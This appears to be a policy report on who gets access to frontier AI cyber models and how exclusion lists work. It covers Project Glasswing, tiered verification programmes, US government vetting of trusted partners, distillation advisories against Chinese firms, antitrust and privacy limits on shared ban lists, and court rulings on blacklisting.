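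Replacing restricted-party checks with a list of approved users matters most to people the supplier knows nothing about, who would pass the checks but are turned away because they are not on the list. It also shifts the burden of proof. Officials need specific facts about a company before they add it to the Entity List, but a company seeking approval has to supply the facts itself, and a refusal does not mean that anyone has found something wrong with it.

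### Two opposite voting rules

American export law has lists of both restricted and approved parties, and the End-User Review Committee votes on both. Adding a company to the Entity List, which is a restricted list, takes a majority vote, and removing it takes a unanimous one. A validated end-user is a foreign company that the US government has approved in advance, so that exporters can send it certain controlled goods without a separate licence for each sale. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, the committee must be unanimous to approve a validated end-user or to add goods to its approval, but a majority can withdraw either.

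The voting rules for the Entity List and the list of approved users make it easier to tighten a restriction than to loosen it. If only Commerce, State, Defense and Energy vote, three of them can put a company on the Entity List, but all four must agree to take it off. All four must also agree to validate a company, while three can end its approval. A single department can therefore keep a company on the Entity List or off the approved list, unless the others win an appeal to a higher committee.

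The committee has 30 days to decide on a validated end-user after the chair circulates a complete application, not counting days spent waiting for more information from the applicant. The government can also nominate a company, and the company can decline.

Exporters can still apply for a licence to supply a company on neither list. Most AI programmes in 2026 had no such alternative, so anyone not on the approved list went without the model or the capability.

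### What a mistake costs

Suppose that 200,000 genuine cyber defenders and 100 attackers posing as defenders want a model that is good at breaking into computer systems. (All the numbers are invented.) The supplier could serve everyone except the people its screening catches. If the screening stops 70 attackers and wrongly refuses 0.02% of the defenders, 30 attackers get access and 40 defenders are refused.

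The supplier could instead make everyone apply. If its reviewers reject 95 of the attackers and the 10% of defenders who lack the right paperwork, five attackers get in and 20,000 defenders are left out. Compared with screening, the approved list keeps out 25 more attackers and 19,960 more defenders, or about 800 defenders for each additional attacker. That tradeoff would be absurd for a service that mostly helps people with recipes and emails, but it may be reasonable for a model that could help someone shut down a power grid, especially if the refused defenders can still use weaker models.

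The supplier will also find it harder to notice its mistakes. Customers are likely to complain if it wrongly closes their accounts, but an organisation it never thought to invite may never learn that it could have had access.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, together with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, which would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic chose the members and offered them up to $100 million in usage credits.

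On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each new member first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

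Anthropic was selecting members mainly for their importance, which makes sense when places are scarce. But a town hospital could not qualify on that basis, however carefully it guarded the model.

In July, CNBC reported that the Trump administration was now deciding who could join Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's similar Daybreak programme (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this.

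### OpenAI's programmes and the approvals of 26 June

OpenAI has limited access to new models for years. According to RUSI, it released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages in 2019 and shared it with selected partners first. In 2026 it offered security researchers and companies special access to GPT-5.5 through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. RUSI notes that some security researchers do not understand what kind of access they have received or how freely they may test a model.

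The US government became directly involved in choosing users on 26 June, when the Commerce Department let Mythos 5 return for what Anthropic called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". Two weeks earlier, the department's letter had led Anthropic to switch off both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 stayed off, because exempting named organisations was practical for Mythos, which had few users, but not for a model meant for the public. Four days later, Commerce lifted the licence requirement altogether, so the exemption was no longer needed.

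Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models only to a small group of partners. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the government had asked for the limited preview, and OpenAI had told it which partners were taking part. But AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that the administration had approved roughly 20 customers, whom OpenAI did not name. Bloomberg reported that officials were approving them one by one, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI called the arrangement a "government access process", which fits these press accounts better than it fits simply sharing names.

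OpenAI accepted the arrangement but wrote in the same announcement that government approval of this kind should not "become the long-term default". It argued that the process kept the best tools from developers, companies, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It said it had agreed because it thought this was the surest way to a general release within weeks.

Neither company published criteria that outsiders could use to apply for these places. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, complained that the administration was deciding company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

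### From invitation to application

Anthropic has since moved towards a list that people can apply to join. On 6 October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes the safeguards on its models for approved security work, and moved Glasswing's members into the highest of three new tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the conditions:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
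|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, checking for flaws | Authorised simulated attacks, writing attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Main things to prove | Identity, the nature of the work, secure logins | Also testing experience, background checks and tighter security | Also authority to test such systems, and why Red Team Access is not enough |
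| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

The evidence required for Red Team Access favours established firms but does not exclude new ones. For example, a two-person security-testing firm set up in Nairobi eight months ago could not use the route for smaller firms, which requires a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates and a recent report or client reference. It could still qualify, whatever its age, if it had recently been credited with finding a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. It could apply for Defense Access with or without that credit.

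Approval does not carry over to an applicant's other accounts, and a firm needs separate permission to use the program for its clients. Members must generally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. Because an approved member's login is worth stealing, Defense Access members must replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December Anthropic will stop accepting these long-lived keys.

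A refused applicant keeps access to the ordinary models and can reapply after seven days, so a wrong refusal does much less harm than it did under Glasswing, which had no open application. Anthropic still reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government.

### The case for a head start

Early access gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers have an equally good tool for finding them. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. By June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, by Anthropic's count.

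A short list of approved users can also protect people who are not on it. When a Glasswing partner fixes a flaw in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, everyone who installs the update benefits. Many of the partners maintain software that the rest of the world uses, which is the best answer to the complaint that Anthropic picked a few large organisations.

This benefit reaches others only if the partners can share what they learn. Glasswing's original terms limited sharing, and Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic's chief executive in May that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic has since relaxed the terms so that partners can share key information outside the programme.

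The head start is also shorter than it looks from the number of flaws found. Anthropic concedes that the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and repairing flaws, and attackers can still exploit a known flaw until someone repairs it. In June it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. New members on the list would find more flaws in that time, but those flaws would not necessarily be repaired faster.

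### Who is left out

Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. The Glasswing programme then had about 200 members. Even if only 200,000 users needed the tools, the programme would have reached one in a thousand of them.

Small organisations often run old systems with few staff to protect them, and a repaired Linux kernel does not help a clinic that never installs the update. In August, Anthropic tried to reach further by making Mythos 5's security abilities available through cybersecurity partners and setting up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

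Larger companies may also gain a commercial advantage from being on the list. RUSI argues that trusted-partner status could be valuable in itself, for example in bids for government contracts. Officials who grant this advantage can also withhold it. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that government involvement in choosing partners could become a weapon, according to Tom's Hardware.

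Foreign users have the least influence over who is approved. Glasswing's expansion to more than 15 countries shows that a list of approved users can include users abroad, but the American government, which approves members, had cut off every foreign user two weeks before the June approvals. RUSI expects such cutoffs to push other countries towards building their own models or relying on open ones, many of them Chinese. If that happens, the American government will have less say over what users in those countries can do.

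### The framework under the June order

President Trump's executive order of 2 June was supposed to turn these improvised choices into a regular process. It gave departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber abilities. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days and work with it to select "trusted partners", who get the model before the public.

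Under the order, this early access is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but there is no test for deciding who qualifies. Another section directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get suitable security tools, including covered models where appropriate. These institutions are a much wider group than 20 unnamed customers.

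The administration finished the framework in early August and presented it to leading AI companies at the White House on 4 August, but did not publish it. Public accounts come from people who attended or heard about the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. The framework also limits access by the developer's own employees during the government's review. Axios could not establish who the trusted partners would be or whether foreign governments could qualify.

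More than two months later, there were still no public criteria for trusted partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Companies that want the status therefore cannot tell what they would have to prove.

The secrecy also affects competition, because the companies at the August meeting know the rules while those without an invitation have to guess. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that smaller and open-source developers fear customers will come to prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Excluding open models could also help them, since their developers avoid the review. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of groups from the left and the right has called for the rules to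 be published.

The good reasons for keeping the tests secret don't apply to the criteria for trusted partners. Hostile governments would learn from published tests which abilities worry American officials most, and developers could tune a model to score just below the threshold. Anthropic publishes detailed conditions for its own program, including for the tier it reviews with the government, and an attacker who reads them still has to produce evidence of meeting them.

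The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards for the government, publish criteria based on what an organisation does. It also wants independent research centres to check the classified tests, because the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. Tech Policy Press suggests pairing the classified tests with a public measure of computing power or capability, so that developers can at least tell whether the government will review their models. Export controls on chips already use published performance limits.

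Developers can in principle ignore the framework, since the order does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing a model. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, nevertheless called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". His description is plausible because the order leaves the Commerce Department's existing export powers intact. A developer that refuses to let officials help choose its first users knows that Commerce has already used those powers to shut down a model three days after its release.

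## Sharing lists between companies and with governments

A developer's ban protects only its own models unless the developer tells other companies or the government what it has found. A warning that identifies the customer more precisely is more useful, but it can also do more damage if it is wrong.

### From patterns to names

A pattern of behaviour, such as hundreds of accounts sending variations of one prompt, is the least risky thing to share. It does not identify anyone, so the company that receives it has to search its own traffic and judge each account on the evidence it finds there.

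Technical indicators, such as network addresses, web domains and hashed prompts, are more specific. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Two companies can compare hashes to see whether they received the same prompt without revealing it to each other. But changing one character changes the whole code, so a distiller can avoid a match by varying every prompt. A network address can also mislead, because thousands of unrelated customers may share it.

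Account identifiers, such as email addresses and payment cards, point to particular customers. Companies can hash them before sharing, but the recipient can hash its own customers' identifiers and see which codes match, so hashing hides only people who are not the recipient's customers. A matching card may also belong to someone whose details a reseller stole.

While a banned person can get a new email address in minutes, a name with a passport number is the hardest identifier to change. That makes it useful against persistent offenders but very harmful to anyone a company banned by mistake.

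Suppose, using invented numbers, that five developers each wrongly ban one honest customer in 1,000, and that their errors are unrelated. An honest customer who uses all five has practically no chance of being banned by all of them. If the developers honoured each other's bans, that customer would have a 0.5% chance of losing access to all five, which would affect about 5,000 of every million such customers. Sharing bans would also catch more real offenders. If each developer alone caught 60% of distillers, the five together would catch about 99%. In practice, both the 0.5% and the 99% would be lower, because a foreign card or private network that looks suspicious to one developer tends to look suspicious to the others, and a distiller careful enough to fool one tends to fool the rest.

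### What the Frontier Model Forum exchanges

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025 all its members agreed to share information about flaws in their models, threats to them and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* gives "potential threat actors" and cyber-threat indicators as examples of threat information members may share.

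In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the Forum to detect distillation that broke their terms of service. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, later told Congress that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it", according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026). The two accounts are compatible if the companies exchange signs of distillation but decide separately what to do about them.

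Some users feared in 2026 that AI companies kept a shared list of banned users, so that anyone banned by one company would be banned by the others. No public evidence shows that such a list exists. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* mentions exchanges of vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, but no customer lists. OpenAI and Google also supplied Singapore subsidiaries of Chinese companies that Anthropic's ownership rule excludes, so neither was simply adopting Anthropic's exclusions. Still, the term "potential threat actors" is broad enough to include a named organisation or person, and the Forum does not publish what its members send each other.

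Even a complete exchange within the Forum would not include developers outside it. Just Security notes that neither SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, nor any smaller company belongs to the Forum. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier developers.

### Antitrust law

An American company can usually choose its own customers, but competitors who agree not to serve someone risk breaking antitrust law, which treats some joint refusals as illegal boycotts. It is therefore safer for Anthropic to warn Google about an account and let Google decide than for the two to agree on a ban.

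Official guidance on what antitrust law allows has been thin since late 2024, when its two federal enforcers, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026 they asked the public about possible new guidance, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). Ten days after Bloomberg's report in April, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he did not want companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", as Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported.

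In July the Justice Department's Antitrust Division resumed issuing business review letters, which tell companies how it views a plan they have submitted, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Return of the DOJ Antitrust Division's Business Review Letters* (2026). Just Security objects that such reviews often take months, far too slow to counter a campaign that can move to new accounts within hours.

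In 2014, enforcers addressed a similar worry by declaring that antitrust law did not prevent legitimate sharing of information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that their statement covered technical indicators and defensive measures, not sensitive business information such as prices and customers. By that standard, sharing a malicious network address is easier to defend than sharing a list of customers.

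Officials have been sceptical of a special exemption for AI companies. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that combining one with regulation "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it could protect the leading companies from new competitors. Even OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Those talks concerned safety in general, though, and agreeing on customers to refuse would be riskier. A refused customer could also sue the companies even if enforcers did not object.

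The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from July 2026, would protect companies that share information in good faith about certain security risks. These include distillation by companies that China, Russia, Iran or North Korea owns, controls or directs, if it significantly threatens national security. In court, companies seeking this protection would have to prove that they had acted only for security.

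The bill says that its information-sharing clause does not permit boycotts. But another clause would let companies agree to limit the "use" of AI to reduce a security risk if they first notify the Justice Department. Companies could argue that this covers a joint refusal to serve a suspected distiller. The notice would be exempt from public disclosure, so the customer might never learn about the agreement.

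Senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, as Gold reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). The Senate had not begun debating its defence bill by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

### Personal data

The July bill would deal with antitrust law but not privacy law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has a wider effect, since it lets companies share cyber-threat indicators on certain conditions "notwithstanding any other law", according to the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). But the 2015 law expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again, and Just Security argues that it does not cover the new AI risks.

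European rules are stricter about lists of people. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to names and email addresses, and to hashed addresses that a recipient can match to its customers. A company can sometimes justify sharing them by its legitimate interest in preventing fraud, but it must weigh that interest against the person's rights. The recipient must normally tell people that it has obtained their data, which is a problem for a developer that wants to monitor a suspect without alerting them. The regulation also restricts private registers of criminal offences, so an entry marked "fraud" needs more legal support than one marked "too many requests".

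The regulation also limits fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision when lenders rely heavily on the score. A shared flag that several AI developers followed automatically might be treated the same way, though a court would first have to find that losing access to AI models significantly affects the person. That would be easier to show for a freelance programmer who uses the models for work than for someone who uses a chatbot for recipes.

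The GDPR protects people and gives company names much less protection, so developers can share a warning about Moonshot AI more easily than one about a Moonshot employee. But a warning about the company would not identify the fake accounts it uses, and the details that do identify them may belong to real people.

### Mastercard's list of dropped merchants

The payments industry has run a shared blacklist for decades. Mastercard's MATCH file (Mastercard Alert to Control High-risk Merchants) records businesses that have lost their card-processing accounts for certain reasons. Mastercard requires acquirers, the banks and payment companies that process merchants' card payments, to search the file before accepting a new merchant and to add any merchant they drop for a reason on a fixed list. The reasons include excessive fraud, money laundering and too many chargebacks, which are payments that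 the cardholder's bank reverses.

An entry stays for five years. It includes the names of the business's main owners, so registering a new company may not help. Mastercard does not check whether the entry is accurate, and the merchant cannot remove it. The acquirer that made the entry can have it removed early if it was a mistake, or if the merchant was listed for failing the card industry's data-security standard and now meets it.

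MATCH is formally only a warning, and another acquirer may still accept a listed merchant. Many refuse because the risk is easy to avoid. The merchant then depends on its former acquirer to correct a mistake, although that acquirer no longer earns anything from the merchant.

A similar file for AI users would need a fixed list of reasons and an expiry date even more than MATCH does. If Anthropic shared a regional ban without the reason, another developer could mistake a student in Shanghai for someone distilling models. With the reason attached, a developer that allowed users from that region could ignore the entry. The file would also need a better way to correct errors than MATCH has, because a company that bans millions of accounts has little reason to spend time on a user it has already dropped.

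### A public accusation without a listing

The US government has also begun sharing information with AI companies. In April 2026 the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios promised to warn them about foreign distillation campaigns and help them coordinate their defenses, according to Security Management. In July the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would exchange information about software vulnerabilities, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

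On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and CISA published advisory AA26-251A, which accuses six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* summarises the accusations:

| Company | What the agencies say it extracted | When |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Capabilities of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models | Since late 2024 |
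| Moonshot AI | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT | From mid-2025 |
| Alibaba | Capabilities of Claude and GPT-5 | Late 2025 |
| MiniMax | Written reasoning and training data | Not stated |
| StepFun | Reasoning and coding abilities | Late 2025 to early 2026 |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | Billions of tokens, or pieces of text, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | By mid-2026 |

Anthropic had already accused five of the six companies. The agencies added StepFun, but did not name Xiaomi or SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused in September. They alleged that the companies used fraudulent accounts and resellers known as "transfer stations", and switched routes automatically when a provider blocked one. They were more careful about the Chinese state, saying only that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". Outsiders cannot tell how much of the evidence came from the agencies'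 own intelligence and how much from the American developers.

An advisory creates no licence requirement and freezes no property, so an American company could lawfully sell StepFun the same things on 9 September as on 7 September. But the advisory gave every developer, cloud provider and reseller six names to look out for, without the vote a listing would have needed.

The agencies also asked companies to share intelligence across model developers, cloud platforms and services that resell access to several models, ExecutiveGov reports. This could help because each sees only part of a campaign. If a reseller strips identifying details from a request, the developer can't tell who sent it, and the reseller may know the customer without recognising the pattern.

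The more troubling advice is to subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. Banned distillers open new accounts, but those who don't know their answers are being altered may go on collecting bad data. A wrongly suspected customer wouldn't know either, and so couldn't appeal. According to The Next Web, the agencies suggest informing legitimate researchers, but this only helps those the company already recognises as legitimate. If companies also shared their suspicions, a wrongly suspected customer might get worse answers from several developers at once and have nothing reliable to compare them with.

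Altering answers is easier to defend if the company only shortens or hides the model's reasoning. Adding errors to the answers could hurt someone who relies on the model for medical information or working software.

A Chinese embassy spokesperson called the American claims a "deliberate attack" on the development of China's AI industry, and Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations", according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's requests for comment.

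CNN's report also quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's warning that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert distillation that amounts to theft. Bessent had issued that warning almost seven weeks earlier, on 22 July (Güldoğan, *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*, 2026), so it was not a response to the advisory.

By early December the government had not publicly carried out the threat against any of the six. Zhipu was already on the Entity List, and the DeepSeek listing that Stan described remained on hold. The November listing of Alibaba's subsidiary Apex concerned chip diversion, not distillation, as Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* also reports. The advisory appeared in the month that Washington and Beijing agreed to extend their trade truce. The government may have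 published an accusation so that it could act without breaking the truce, though no official has given this reason.

Some of the accused companies have since run into trouble, but it isn't clear that the advisory caused it. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, missed its expected November release, and a person familiar with the matter said the new limits on renting chips abroad could delay it further. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that measures against distillation would affect updates to existing models sooner, while the chip limits would do more to slow the training of new ones. Moonshot denies that distillation contributed to the improvements in its Kimi K3 model.

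## What a government or a company owes the person it excludes

The US Constitution limits what officials may do to someone they put on a list, although it gives less protection to people and companies abroad. It does not bind Anthropic or OpenAI, so their users have only the rights in their contracts and in consumer, privacy and discrimination law.

| | Entity List (Commerce) | Section 1260H list (Pentagon) | Ban by an AI company |
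|---|---|---|---|
| Source of power | Statute | Statute | Contract with the user |
| Standard of evidence | Reasonable cause, based on specific facts | Evidence that a reasonable person could accept | The company's own judgement |
| Notice beforehand | None | Required by a court ruling of August 2026, barring a specific need for haste | Usually none |
| Reasons | A sentence or two, often for a whole group | A published justification for each company | A general ground, sometimes none |
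| Publication | Federal Register | Federal Register, except classified parts | Only total numbers |
| Who must obey | Anyone supplying items under US export law, in any country | The Pentagon and, for some spending, two other departments | That company alone |
| Penalty for supplying the excluded party | Up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine if wilful, otherwise civil fines | None for ordinary sales | None |
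| Review | A vote of several departments, and very little by courts | Federal courts | The company's own appeal form |

Of the two government lists, the Entity List has the heavier penalties and gives judges less to do.

### Leaving the Entity List

A listed company can ask the End-User Review Committee to remove or change its entry by writing to the chair with its reasons. The departments vote under the same deadline as for a new listing, but they must agree unanimously, and the company cannot appeal. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's procedure, the reply must give the decision and say that it is final, but officials need not explain a refusal.

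The company must therefore answer a case it has mostly not seen. Global Times reports that MSFusion, one of the firms BIS listed with Megaspeed in November 2026, had denied any shareholding link with Megaspeed a week earlier. Because BIS did not publish what link it meant, MSFusion can't tell whether proof about its shareholders would help. A company may do better by changing its conduct. BIS listed Sandvine, a Canadian maker of network-monitoring equipment, in February 2024 over its sales to Egypt, and removed it eight months later, after Sandvine had begun to leave dozens of undemocratic countries.

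Courts offer listed companies little help. The Administrative Procedure Act normally lets a company ask a judge to overturn a decision that is arbitrary or lacks evidence, but Congress exempted decisions under the export control act from that review. The D.C. Circuit (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington, noted this exemption in a case about Changji Esquel, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang and which BIS had listed over forced labour. A listed company can still argue that officials did something the statute plainly forbids or violated the Constitution.

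Both arguments are hard to win. *Contrary to National Security*, an article in the *Columbia Journal of Transnational Law*, reports that Esquel complained of receiving no notice and no chance to rebut the findings, but that the trial judge deferred to the government on foreign policy. The campaign group GLJ-ILRF reported that the appeals court then left Esquel on the list, finding it unlikely to prove that human rights were an invalid ground for listing. FedEx also lost a suit over export controls, though the article suggests that it might have done better under the Administrative Procedure Act.

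If Alibaba sues over the listing of Apex, its Singapore subsidiary, it will face the same limits, and a judge probably could not review whether BIS had enough evidence.

### The No Fly List

Courts have done more for people whom the government stops from flying, because Americans have a constitutional interest in travel. In *Latif v. Holder*, 13 citizens and permanent residents who could not board flights sued in 2010. They had applied to the government's redress programme, but officials replied without telling them whether they were on the No Fly List. In June 2014 Anna Brown, a federal judge in Oregon, ruled that this violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. A few months later the government told seven of the 13 that they were not on the list.

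Since 2015, US citizens and permanent residents who cannot board a flight have been able to find out whether they are on the No Fly List. If they are, officials may give them an unclassified summary of the reasons and must consider a written reply. The head of the Transportation Security Administration then decides. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, accepted this procedure in *Kashem v. Barr*. It refused the remaining plaintiffs' requests to see the underlying evidence, question witnesses and hold the government to a stricter standard than reasonable suspicion, largely because of the need to protect secrets.

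A government can also try to end a lawsuit by taking the person off its list. Officials removed Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, in 2016 while his suit was pending, and said they would not put him back based on what they knew at the time. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 2024 that this promise was not enough to end the case, because officials could still list him again if he did the same things.

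In 2004 an FBI agent misread a form and nominated Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, for the No Fly List. Police arrested her at San Francisco airport in January 2005. She learned of the agent's mistake nine years later, through a trial.

An AI customer could not rely on these rulings directly, because nobody has a constitutional right to buy advanced chips or use a chatbot.

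### Chinese companies and the Pentagon's list

Companies on the Section 1260H list can seek ordinary judicial review, and several had at least some success in 2026. Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars, won the broadest ruling. Garcia (2026) wrote for the D.C. Circuit in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* on 18 August that the Pentagon must show a company the unclassified evidence and let it respond before making the listing final.

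The reasoning depends on the "stigma-plus" doctrine, under which damage to reputation triggers due process only when combined with the loss of a legal right. The doctrine goes back to a 1971 Wisconsin case in which a police chief had posted notices in liquor shops forbidding the sale of alcohol to a named woman. Hesai had lost the right to compete for certain government contracts, and it did not have to name a contract it wanted.

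The Pentagon objected that companies could use a warning to hide their ownership. The judges accepted that a specific risk of this could justify skipping notice, but the Pentagon had not shown one. Hesai is publicly traded and already knew that officials were interested in it. The court left the listing in place and sent the case back so that Hesai could respond.

The Wisconsin notice to shopkeepers resembles the Entity List even more closely, since BIS also tells sellers whom they may not supply. A listed company could try to use the Hesai ruling against BIS. It would first have to show that it has constitutional rights, which companies with no presence in the United States generally lack, and that it had a legal right to receive American exports.

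Four days before the Hesai ruling, the same judge had rejected a due process claim from the drone maker DJI. The outcomes differed mostly because the lawyers had made different arguments (Garcia 2026, *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*). DJI relied only on the claim that the listing largely shut it out of its trade, not on its exclusion from contracts. That claim was hard to support for a company that still leads the world market.

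The DJI case also shows how little evidence the Pentagon needs. It inferred that DJI was receiving state aid after a news article described the company as one of 1,636 with a status that brings subsidies and tax breaks. The judges found that inference reasonable. But the Pentagon had blacked out its entire explanation of how DJI contributes to China's defence industry, and the trial judge had upheld that finding without reading the unredacted version. The appeals court reversed on this point.

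On 7 August a judge in Washington temporarily barred the Pentagon from enforcing its listing of WuXi AppTec, a Chinese pharmaceutical services company, after finding fault with the facts behind all three of the government's reasons, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). The opinion, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), compares the listing to a scarlet letter that warns others to keep away.

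Alibaba's victory in October was much narrower. It had sued on 23 June, claiming that the listing had no factual basis and was made without due process. It also challenged a law that stops Pentagon contractors from using lobbyists who work for listed companies, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense*. The Business Times' *Alibaba wins ruling on lobbying ban tied to US blacklisting* reports that Washington's biggest lobbying firms had hurried to drop Alibaba and other Chinese clients.

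On 26 October Judge Eumi Lee blocked the government from enforcing the lobbying restriction against Alibaba. According to Fakti's *Alibaba wins legal battle against Pentagon*, she thought the company, which had lost chances to put its case to Congress and the administration, was likely to succeed with its free-speech claim. Alibaba can hire lobbyists again, including to argue for its removal from the list, but the judge left it listed until she had examined the Pentagon's evidence.

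### Two rulings on Anthropic

In March 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. Two courts then reached opposite results. The case concerns a supplier, but it raises the question of what the government owes an American company it calls a danger.

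In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The statute in her case covers risks from an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. The government's only analysis was a four-page memo, written after two of the three measures it was supposed to justify. Its main claim was that Anthropic could disable or change Claude during a military operation. According to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026), the government did not dispute Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot reach a model once the military has installed it.

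Lin concluded that notice and a chance to reply would have corrected this mistake before it did harm. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. One sign was that, a day after the designation became final, the official who had written the memo said in an email that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. She ruled for Anthropic on free speech, due process and the statute, and decided to cancel the designation.

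The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The statute in that case covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product. The majority found that manipulation under the statute requires no bad motive, and that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that the government could use the same reading against a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay.

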